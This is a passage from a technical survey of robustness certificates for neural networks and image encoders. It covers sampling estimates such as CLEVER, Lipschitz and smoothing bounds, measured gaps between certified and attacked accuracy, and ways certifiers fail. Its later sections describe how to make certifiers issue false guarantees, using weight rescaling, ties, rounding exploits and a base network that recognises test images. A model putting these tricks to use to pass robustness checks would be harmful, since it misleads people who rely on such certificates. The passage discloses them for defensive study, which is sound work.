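Consider a single output with gradient g at an input with d values. In a random direction u of length 1, the slope is g·u. Choose axes so that g lies along the first one, which makes the slope ‖g‖u₁. The squares of the d coordinates of u add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical slope is therefore

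‖g‖/√d.

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the slope in a random direction is typically about 388 times smaller than the maximum slope. Testing more random directions helps little, since the steepest of 10,000 has only about 1% of the maximum slope, and the steepest of a million about 1.3%.

The error is smaller when an encoder stretches many directions. The typical ratio is then the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian divided by √d. With 768 features, the Frobenius norm is at most √768 times the spectral norm, so the typical ratio is at least 14 times too small. The factor approaches 388 when one direction dominates.

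*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change a linear classifier's label, where d is the input dimension. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extend this result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat, and report that the resulting estimates are accurate for deep networks.

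Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest successful perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. Searching a subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces this factor to 10, so even a heavily restricted search is far more effective than random noise.

### What 10,000 successful random tests prove

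Random tests support a statistical guarantee. If a share p of random perturbations causes a failure, the probability that 10,000 independent draws produce no failure is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.03%. So after 10,000 draws without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the perturbations were drawn.

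A finite set of perturbation tests does not give an upper bound on the worst-case change. Take an encoder with one feature, which has slope 1 along a single direction in the space of 224×224 colour images and slope 0 in every perpendicular direction. Suppose the perturbations have norm 1 and the feature may change by at most 0.05. The worst perturbation changes it by 1, which is 20 times the tolerance. A random perturbation typically changes it by 0.0026, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ exceed the tolerance.

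Randomised smoothing can give a worst-case guarantee from random samples only because the smoothing lemma limits how fast the vote shares change as the input changes. Without such a limit, results at the tested inputs do not bound the output at untested ones.

### Could a fine enough grid give a proof?

Any upper bound L on the encoder's Lipschitz constant limits how much the features can change between tested perturbations. If a tested perturbation moves the features by a distance s, every perturbation within r of it moves them by at most s + Lr. If every perturbation in the ball lies within r of a tested one, and s + Lr is at most the tolerance t for each test, the tests prove that no perturbation in the ball moves the features by more than t.

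The clean image is a test with s = 0, which gives the familiar radius t/L. If we want to double that radius by testing more points, each test covers a ball of radius at most t/L, half the radius of the ball we need to cover. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d, so we need at least 2^d tests. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, that is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Enlarging the radius by 10% takes more than 10³² tests.

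A grid of tests is practical when the perturbation has only one or two parameters. For example, adding the same number b to every pixel value of a 224×224 colour image gives a perturbation of norm 388|b|. For a 1-Lipschitz encoder, about 3,900 evenly spaced tests are enough to ensure that the output at any b between −0.1 and 0.1 is within 0.01 of the output at the nearest tested value. These tests can prove stability to uniform brightness changes in that range, but not to other perturbations.

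### CLEVER: estimating the maximum from samples

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to avoid exhaustive search with statistics. Their score, CLEVER, estimates the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between the predicted class's score and that of a target class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the norm of the gap's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
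2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value a, and the probability that a maximum is below y is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a.
4. Use the fitted a as the local constant. The score is the gap at the image divided by a, capped at 5.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, and it passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all the images.

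A good fit to the sampled maxima does not rule out a steep region too small for the samples to hit. The sampled points are also far from where attacks succeed, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. On CIFAR-10, fewer than one sampled point in 10¹³ lies within a distance of 4.95 of the image.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the average size of successful perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest one that works. The table gives Euclidean results with the runner-up class as the target. The last column uses an older method by Wood and Zhang (1996), which measures slopes between pairs of random points instead of gradients.

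| Network | Successful attack | CLEVER | Slopes between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 | 7.921 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.212 | 0.134 | – |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.287 | 0.234 | – |

A valid certified radius cannot exceed the size of a successful attack. Radii estimated from pair slopes far exceed this limit, as the dimension argument predicts, because a random pair seldom lines up with the steepest direction. CLEVER does much better, but for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, its average score is more than twice the attack's average perturbation. For Inception-v3, the average score is below the attack's average, but the score exceeded the attack's perturbation on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues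 describe the excess in these cases as fairly small.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) compares CLEVER's estimates with exact values on small networks, measuring perturbations by their largest entry. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of the constant was 37% too low on average, which would make a radius computed from it about 59% too large. Taking the largest sampled gradient instead gave an estimate 42% too low, in about a sixtieth of the time. On synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, so it can err in either direction.

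### Goodfellow's objection

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which a staircase function, placed in front of a fragile network, rounds each pixel value up to a multiple of 1/255. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER samples only zero gradients, so it treats the network as constant.

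Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, because a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant and one could object that CLEVER was never meant for it. The new function has a finite but enormous Lipschitz constant. If the ramps take up one part in 10¹² of the pixel range, there is less than an 8% chance that any of the 512,000 samples for an ImageNet image lands on a ramp in any of its 150,528 values, so CLEVER most likely still misses the ramps.

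Numerical rounding can accidentally have the same effect, for example when a sigmoid saturates and its gradient is rounded to exactly zero. The user gets a good score and no warning. Goodfellow points out that such a score only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is for designers who know their own network. Such a designer can use a technique from Athalye and colleagues, running the staircase normally but treating it as the identity when computing gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet. With the runner-up class as the target, the score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing each colour channel to 3 bits and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

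The substitute gradient handles a staircase that the designer knows about, but not accidental masking or steep regions that sampling misses. It also ignores the jumps between steps. With 3-bit colour, an arbitrarily small change can push a pixel value over a threshold and change the rounded value by 0.125, so the score can still be too high for the network with rounding.

### Sampling estimates in 2025 and 2026

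According to the review by Luo and colleagues, CLEVER-type methods are scalable and often tight but do not provide formal certificates. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) nevertheless suggests fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to slopes between pairs of recorded data points to estimate the Lipschitz constant its safety method needs. If the estimate is too low, it could undermine the method's safety guarantee.

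*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes a measure of how sensitive the predicted probabilities are at the input itself. For a confident prediction with score gap G, the measure is roughly e^(−G) times the squared norm of the gap's gradient. At a gap of 10, e^(−G) is about 1/22,000, so a steep network can look insensitive just because its prediction is confident. The paper describes its guarantee as covering expected sensitivity, unlike Lipschitz bounds, which cover the worst case.

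Nazarov and colleagues instead improve the sampling by dividing the input space into regions and repeatedly sampling the one with the highest score. The score combines the steepest slope found so far with a bonus for regions that are variable or little explored. With 60,000 samples per network, this method found steeper slopes than uniform sampling. Within a minute, it could handle networks with 11 hidden layers of 64 neurons, while the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis could handle three such layers.

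These gains may not carry over to images. At the paper's setting, the method splits a region after 2, 4, 8, … samples, so 60,000 samples produce 15 splits and leave at least 769 of a 784-pixel image's pixel ranges undivided. On one larger network, the paper calls LipSDP's upper bound very loose because it is at least 356% above the sampled value. But the exact Lipschitz constant is unknown for that network, so part of the gap may exist because the sampled value is too low.

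### How to report both bounds

A finite check is most useful alongside a certificate for the same encoder:

1. Fix the input, the norm, the tolerance t, the ball and any preprocessing, and use them for both calculations.
2. Compute an upper bound U on the local Lipschitz constant over the ball. For small networks, the local method of Xu and Sivaranjani can do this. The certified radius is t/U or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller.
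3. Run APGD on the feature distance from several random starts, and reduce ε to find the smallest perturbation that exceeds t. Compute Jacobian norms at the points it reaches. The largest ratio or slope is a lower bound ℓ on the local constant.
4. Check that ℓ ≤ U and that no successful perturbation is smaller than the certified radius. A violation means that one of the calculations is wrong. A strong attack could expose an error like the incorrect ELU slopes described earlier.
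5. Report both ends of each interval for every input, with the number of attack steps and restarts. For a smoothed encoder, add σ, the number of noisy copies and the confidence level.

For example, let t = 1 and U = 20 over a ball of radius 0.2, and suppose the smallest successful perturbation found has norm 0.12. The true radius is then between 0.05 and 0.12, and the local constant is between 8.3 and 20. A CLEVER-type estimate may suggest where in that range the constant lies, but it cannot replace either bound.

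## How conservative are the certificates in practice?

Several teams have computed a certificate and run a search on the same network. The true value lies between the two results, so the certificate is off by at most the ratio between them. For Lipschitz constants, measured ratios range from about 1.1 to more than 10¹¹, depending mostly on how the network was trained.

### Ordinary networks

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares product bounds with local Lipschitz constants estimated by gradient ascent in balls of radius 0.15. ResNet-110 is an ordinary 110-layer classifier, and LiResNet is a residual network designed to keep its product bound small. The second column gives the standard deviation of the noise added to the training images.

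| Network | Training noise | Local estimate | Product bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 | 1.7 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.1 |
| LiResNet | 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.50 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ |
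| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

For ResNet-110, training with the strongest noise cut the local estimate by a factor of 62, but the product bound rose more than fivefold.

With a margin of 10, the product bound for the first ResNet-110 would give a certified radius of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step is a perturbation of 0.004, so this certificate covers no other image that a standard file can store. At that margin, the same is true of any bound above about 1,800. The local estimate of 235 would give a radius of 0.03, but this radius is not certified because the estimate is not an upper bound.

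The certificates are also conservative when measured by accuracy. Leino and colleagues attacked an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and 96.9% of the test images were still classified correctly, but the product bound certified none of them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, 31.9% were still classified correctly under attack, and the bound again certified none.

Bose's older comparison gives much smaller ratios because the networks are small. For a small convolutional classifier with 54% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, the product bound was 727 and the largest measured slope was 19.28, a ratio of 38. For a fully connected MNIST network, the largest measured slope was 27.9. The product bound was 998, or 36 times that slope, and a tighter bound from semidefinite programming was 407, or 15 times.

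These ratios depend heavily on how one searches for the largest slope. Elsewhere in the same paper, a CIFAR-10 network with almost the same product bound, 733, has a largest measured slope of 2.25, so the ratio is 325. Comparing pairs of test images is a weak search, so the true ratios are probably smaller than these.

### Networks trained against their own bound

The gap is far smaller when training penalises the bound that the certificate uses. The table gives results for GloRo, from Leino and colleagues, and for the largest SLL network in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). Each row uses the same radius for the certificate and the attack.

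| Network | ε | Clean | Certified | Correct after attack | Attacked ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 1.02 |
| GloRo, MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% | 1.30 |
| GloRo, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% | 1.18 |
| GloRo, Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 32.3% | 1.44 |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 73.3% | 65.8% | 70.3% | 1.07 |
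| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 73.3% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 1.12 |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 73.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 1.17 |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 73.3% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 1.44 |

The GloRo evaluation used PGD, a weaker attack than the AutoAttack used for SLL, so the GloRo gaps may be somewhat exaggerated. The SLL paper's text mentions gaps of up to 21.7 points, but the largest gap in its tables is 14.6. On CIFAR-100, the ratio for the largest SLL network rises from 1.17 at radius 36/255 to 1.88 at radius 1.

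Ratios of accuracies understate the difference in radii. By interpolation between the SLL rows, half of the CIFAR-10 test images have a certified radius of about 0.45 or more, and half are still classified correctly under AutoAttack at radii up to about 0.71. By that measure, the certified radius is too small by a factor of at most about 1.6.

A small gap between attacked and certified accuracy doesn't mean that either is high. Leino and colleagues also tested an older training method that certifies with a convex relaxation of the network. On CIFAR-10, its attacked accuracy was 56.2% and its certified accuracy was 50.9%, a ratio of 1.10, but both figures are lower than GloRo's.

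### What the gap consists of

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score F that is zero on the decision boundary. Its certified radius is |F(x)|/L. If the nearest boundary point is a distance D away and s is the average slope of F along the straight line to it, then |F(x)| = sD, so

certified radius / true distance = s / L.

The two are equal only if s = L. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to achieve this. Their score is the distance to the boundary, with a sign for the class. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out that an attacker needs only one gradient step against such a classifier, because the gradient points along the shortest path to the boundary and the score gives the path's length.

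For other networks, s/L is the product of three fractions: the average slope divided by the local constant (the steepest slope nearby), the local constant divided by the global constant (the steepest slope anywhere), and the global constant divided by the product bound. Leino and colleagues measured enough to estimate the last two fractions. They searched for the steepest slope anywhere and for the steepest slope within ε of each test image.

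| GloRo network | Product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Mean of steepest slopes found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

If the searches came close to the true maxima, multiplying the layers' bounds together loosens the CIFAR-10 bound by a factor of 1.4, and using a global constant loosens it by a further factor of 3. On Tiny-ImageNet, the factors are 2.1 and 7. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the mean local slope was 96 and the product bound was above 10⁷.

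On CIFAR-10, GloRo's certified accuracy is 10.8 percentage points below its accuracy under PGD, and this gap can be divided in a similar way. A tighter global bound could add at most about six points to the certified accuracy (see the section on training). The remaining five or so must come from local flatness that no global constant can reflect, or from images that a better attack would break.

Recovering the part due to local flatness requires more information about the network than L and the margin. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the margin certificate is tight given only those two values, because some function with the same L and margin reaches a tie at exactly the certified distance.

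This also helps to explain why the gap widens with the radius, since the score has more room to flatten out over a longer path. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same pattern for 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel, tested on pet photographs using the most damaging of three attacks on each image. It suggests that the output change assumed by the certificate becomes harder to produce as ε grows, and that the attacks may be missing the worst case. It also notes that networks that are robust at larger radii are less accurate.

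### Letting L grow during training

*LiST* (Lipschitz Scaling Training) varies the allowed Lipschitz constant L while keeping the architecture and the type of certificate fixed. After each pass through the training data, the program finds the temperature T that would best match the network's confidence to its accuracy on held-out images, then divides L by T. This lowers L when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and raises it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, with a spread of less than 3%.

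Chiron and colleagues compare this with networks trained at fixed values of L. They certify at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14, but attack at 0.5, so the certified and attacked accuracies are not directly comparable. Their results still limit the gap at 36/255. Attacked accuracy at that radius cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it should be at least as high as at 0.5, because an image that is robust up to 0.5 is also robust up to 0.14.

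| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Certified, ε = 36/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.5 | Possible gap at 36/255 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 0 to 7 |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 0 to 16 |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 0 to 38 |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 11 to 56 |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 32 to 88 |
| LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 9 to 52 |
| LiST, loss offset 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 0 to 14 |

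At L = 128, at least 42 times as many images survive the attack as have a certificate, probably because of the loss function. A certificate at 36/255 needs a margin of 0.2 for L = 1 but 25.6 for L = 128. Cross-entropy is already close to zero at a margin of 10, so training does little to increase the margin further. The network remains fairly robust because its actual slope is below the limit L, but the certificate is calculated from L.

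Choosing L for calibration therefore does not make the certificates tight, and Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that it need not maximise certified accuracy. LiST does have the lowest calibration error in the comparison, with confidence and accuracy differing by 0.79 percentage points on average. Adding an offset to the loss, which requires larger margins, nearly doubles certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

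The table's certified figure for plain LiST, 34.5%, is uncertain. It is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but a separate experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, gives 25.8%. On CIFAR-100, LiST certifies 10.4% of images, while 21.3% survive the larger attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures are 12.9% and 21.5%.

### Smoothed encoders under attack

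Xia and colleagues attacked the smoothed encoders whose certificates appeared earlier. Both the certificates and the attacks concern whether the cosine between the perturbed and clean features stays above 0.5. The table is for σ = 0.5 with the denoiser and mapper in place. Values in the last three columns are interpolated between the published radii, so they are approximate.

| Encoder | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Survive APGD at 2 | Survive APGD at 4 | Half certified up to | Half survive up to | Ratio |
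|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.2% | 0.8% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 0.45 | 4.6 | 10 |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.4% | 2.3% | 97.0% | 45.8% | 0.52 | 3.8 | 7 |
| EVA-CLIP | 22.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 5.0% | 0.38 | 1.3 | 3 |

These ratios depend a good deal on the strength of the attack. Under plain PGD, half of the CLIP images survived perturbations of up to about 13, which would give a ratio of 29. APGD lowered the ratio to 10. At ε = 8, 79.8% of CLIP's features survived PGD, but only 5.4% survived APGD. A stronger attack might lower the ratio further.

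Xia and colleagues gave the attack full access to the denoiser, the encoder and the mapper, and it minimised the cosine directly. They do not say how many noisy copies it averaged at each step. If it averaged only a few, it was weaker than it could have been, so the survival rates are best read as loose upper limits.

The results for labels give more reason for caution. With a classifier on top of the smoothed CLIP features, accuracy under APGD was 86.8% at ε = 0.5 and 86.2% at ε = 16. An attack that barely does better with 32 times the budget is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. At ε = 16, the attack on the features had pushed 99.4% of them more than 60 degrees from where they started, which is hard to reconcile with such a small drop in accuracy. Perhaps the features moved in directions that the classifier ignores, or the attack used to measure accuracy was less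 effective. An attack aimed at the class scores would be a better test. Until someone runs that test, we can learn little about the certificate from the ratio of 1.7 between attacked accuracy (87.0%) and certified accuracy (50.0%) at ε = 1.

Sampling explains only a small part of the feature gap, since allowing for it would shrink a typical radius by roughly a sixth.

Much of the rest comes from the theorem, which has to hold for every encoder with the same average cosine between noisy and clean features. A certified radius of 4.6 at σ = 0.5 would require a robustness score S within about 3 × 10⁻²³ of 1. No real encoder is likely to score that high, and sampling could not confirm it if one did. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a constant encoder, whose output no attack can change, could not be certified beyond a radius of about 1.3. So the certificate would miss most of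 CLIP's apparent robustness even if it were all real.

Xia and colleagues also attacked multimodal language models that use smoothed encoders. These attacks could change every pixel value by up to 16/255, which on a 224×224 image allows a total change with a Euclidean norm of 24. The mean certified radius for CLIP at the same noise level, σ = 0.25, is 0.27, about 90 times smaller, so the certificates don't apply to these tests.

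The measured protection is still large. Under an attack called FOA, LLaVA-1.5 classified 3.8% of images correctly with its original encoder and 87.2% with the smoothed one. For captions, the figure rose from 1% to 65%. When the attack could change pixel values by 32/255, classification accuracy with smoothing fell to 35.2%. Averaging over noise alone, without the denoiser or mapper, gave 70.4% at the smaller budget. Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations, which were not designed for a randomised encoder, so an attack that averages over the noise might do considerably more damage.

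### Adding the base network's Lipschitz constant to smoothing

Delattre and colleagues try to recover some of what the smoothing theorem gives away. The worst case in that theorem is a base network whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at a plane. If the base score has Lipschitz constant L, it cannot jump. The fastest it can rise is along a ramp of width 1/L, and the slope of the smoothed score is then at most

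L × P(the noise lands on the ramp).

The average score p determines the ramp's position. Dividing the slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), as in the original proof, gives a Lipschitz constant for the transformed score. This constant replaces 1/σ in the certificate. The method has to average continuous scores rather than votes, because votes change discontinuously.

With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p just above 0.5, the ramp is 0.25 wide and centred on the image. The noise lands on the ramp with probability 0.70, so the slope after smoothing is 4 × 0.70 = 2.8. Dividing by φ(0) = 0.40 gives 7.0, compared with 1/σ = 8.3, so the certified radius grows by 18%. At p = 0.99 the gain is about 11%. If σ is 0.5 instead, the gain falls to 1%, because the ramp is so narrow relative to the noise that it is almost the same as a jump.

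Delattre and colleagues tested this on a LiResNet for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.12. The new certified-accuracy curve lies between the standard one and the accuracy under PGD. They present the new curve as an explanation of the gap rather than a guarantee, because they obtain L by gradient ascent.

The theorem also requires L to hold wherever the noise may land, and noise with σ = 0.12 on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 6.7, so even an exact local constant for a ball of radius 0.15 would not be enough. Using the product bound instead restores the guarantee. For the LiResNet trained with the most noise, this bound is 6, which leaves a gain of about 8% for uncertain predictions. For ResNet-110, whose product bounds are around 10¹⁰ or higher, the ramp is indistinguishable from a jump and there is no gain.

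The PGD curve is probably too high as well, because the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly. Delattre and colleagues expect that a stronger or better-targeted attack would lower the curve.

Delattre and colleagues also studied the statistical part of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy. The general formula with both pA and pB can certify an image even when the winning class has less than half the votes, but it needs a confidence interval for every class. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, each interval may use only a thousandth of the permitted failure probability. They therefore use a first batch of noisy copies to merge the unlikely classes into one group, which usually leaves three to five groups to bound. On ImageNet this did well across the range of radii, while the older methods each did well at only one end. They conclude that better intervals do not fully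 explain the gap.

### Certified radii beside visible changes

Most of these certificates, whether tight or loose, cover changes that nobody could see. The table compares typical radii with the size of two simple edits: brightening the whole image by one step out of 255, and turning one black pixel white.

| Image | Brighten by one step | One pixel, black to white | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
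| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.58 (GloRo) |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 0.22 | 1.73 | 0.14 (usual benchmark) |
| Photograph, 224×224 colour | 1.52 | 1.73 | 0.46 (CLIP features, mean) |

Only the MNIST radius covers either edit. It allows a uniform change of 14 brightness steps, which is visible on a plain background. The usual CIFAR-10 radius does not cover a uniform brightening of one step, and the average CLIP certificate covers less than a third of a step.

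Larger radii can be certified, but for fewer images. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at radius 3.0, which corresponds to brightening the photograph by two steps. Moving an object or changing the light in a scene produces perturbations many times larger, so the certificates in this section give no information about such natural changes. They are informative about an adversary who makes a very small change to many pixels or a somewhat larger one to a few.

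## When does a valid-looking certificate fail or certify the wrong thing?

A proof doesn't protect the user if the program that applies it has a bug, or if the proof covers a different network, input or distance from the one that matters to them, and the user can't detect either problem from the certified radius alone.

### Bugs in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the reference code for GloRo issue false certificates. In one test, they trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last, which leaves the function essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, compared with 62.8% for a network properly trained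 with GloRo. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. Power iteration rescales its trial vector to length 1 at every step, and the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. This hardly matters for ordinary weights, but when a layer's weights are tiny, the added number can exceed the vector's length, so the rescaled vector is too short and the estimated norm is too low. Anyone could publish a fragile model with weights like these, and a user who checked it with this code would believe it was robust.

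The second bug concerns ties. Leino and colleagues designed GloRo so that the "not certified" class always wins on a decision boundary. To compute the "not certified" score, the code should leave out only the winning class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, nothing remains, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third problem is rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

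Stopping power iteration early can also inflate a radius, because the estimates approach the norm from below. In the earlier test on random matrices, they were on average 3.3% too low after ten steps. If the norms of twelve layers were each too low by that much, their product would be a third too low and every radius would be 50% too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. To keep the fractions short, it truncates matrix entries to 16 decimal places, bounds the resulting error and adds that bound to the norm. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the replacement took 17 minutes and gave a certified robust accuracy of 95.40% at ε = 0.3, 0.01 percentage points below the original code's figure. On a CIFAR-10 network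 it took 19 hours, and the difference was 0.22 percentage points. The original code's errors therefore had little effect on the results for networks that nobody had tampered with.

The verified program handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, but real hardware rounds them.

### Rounding errors in Lipschitz certificates

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, show that an attacker can exploit even very small rounding errors. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula, but rounding can make the computed distance slightly too large. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed distance, then searches many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changes the label. It succeeded on about half of the random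 linear classifiers they tested. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the perturbation's size instead of the measured size, the success rate fell to about 5%, so many of the earlier successes may have come from rounding in that measurement.

They also tested a neural network verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For each of 9,671 MNIST images, they found a perturbation that changed the predicted label, then used the verifier to check whether the network was robust at that distance. The verifier wrongly certified the network as robust for 1,531 of the images.

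In one such violation on MNIST, the error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place. Subtracting a small constant from every radius would cover errors of that size, but no constant is safe for all models. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs in the billions for which the rounding error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

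Rounding errors are less of a problem for networks with a small Lipschitz constant, which don't amplify them much. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) puts these errors at around 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻⁴ in half precision, and notes that a program can track them during the forward pass.

If rounding can change each score by up to r, a safe certificate subtracts 4r from the margin, 2r for the scores at the clean input and 2r for those at the perturbed one. This correction can be large at low precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, so rounding a score near 10 can change it by about 0.03 even if every earlier calculation was exact. The correction is then 0.125, which, with L = 1 and a margin of 0.20, would reduce the certified radius from 0.14 to 0.05. Brau and colleagues raise this issue for LipNeXt,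 whose true Lipschitz constant at reduced precision depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### How rounding breaks randomised smoothing

Rounding causes a different problem for smoothing, whose theorem makes no assumptions about the base network. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the original value determines which rounded sums can occur. A base network can therefore use the rounded sums to recognise the original image.

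Voráček and Hein built an example in which the base network takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for almost all noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual algorithm certifies label 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. But the smoothed network returns 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 away and therefore inside the certified radius.

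The effect is stronger for images because every pixel provides information. The construction was also extended to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images sorted into two classes. The algorithm certified the correct label for every image at radius 3, although a perturbation of norm at most 1 changes each predicted label. A dishonest company could add such a component to an ordinary network and pass a robustness test on known images.

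Their remedy is to have the base network round each noisy pixel to a whole brightness step. The theorem covers the rounding because the rounding is part of the base network. The program can then draw the whole-number result directly, using random bits and a precise table of probabilities, instead of adding noise in floating point. With this method, the certified radius in the one-line example falls to 0.6, which is valid.

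On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the sound and unsound versions differed by at most one percentage point in certified accuracy. The unsound version took 9.82 seconds per image. The sound version took 9.87 seconds when all images shared the same noise and 31.7 seconds when each image had fresh noise.

### A 0.001 failure probability over many inputs

The failure probability α applies to each input separately, so if α = 0.001 and the noise is independent across inputs, the chance that at least one of 1,000 certificates is false can be as high as 63%. Sharing the noise between inputs doesn't change the average number of false certificates, but one unlucky draw may make many certificates false at once.

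Setting α = 0.001/n gives 99.9% confidence that all n certificates hold. This works even with shared noise, since the probability that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For a million inputs, α is 10⁻⁹, which lowers the radius only from 1.15 to 1.13 in the earlier example with 99,000 votes out of 100,000. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ.

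Rerunning the algorithm on the same input also increases the failure probability. If a user reruns it up to 20 times until it stops abstaining, that probability may be as high as 2%.

The same caution applies to attacks on smoothed networks. Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21% on MNIST, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these results. They point out that the attack tried many candidates and apparently accepted a simple majority of noisy votes as proof of a changed label, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

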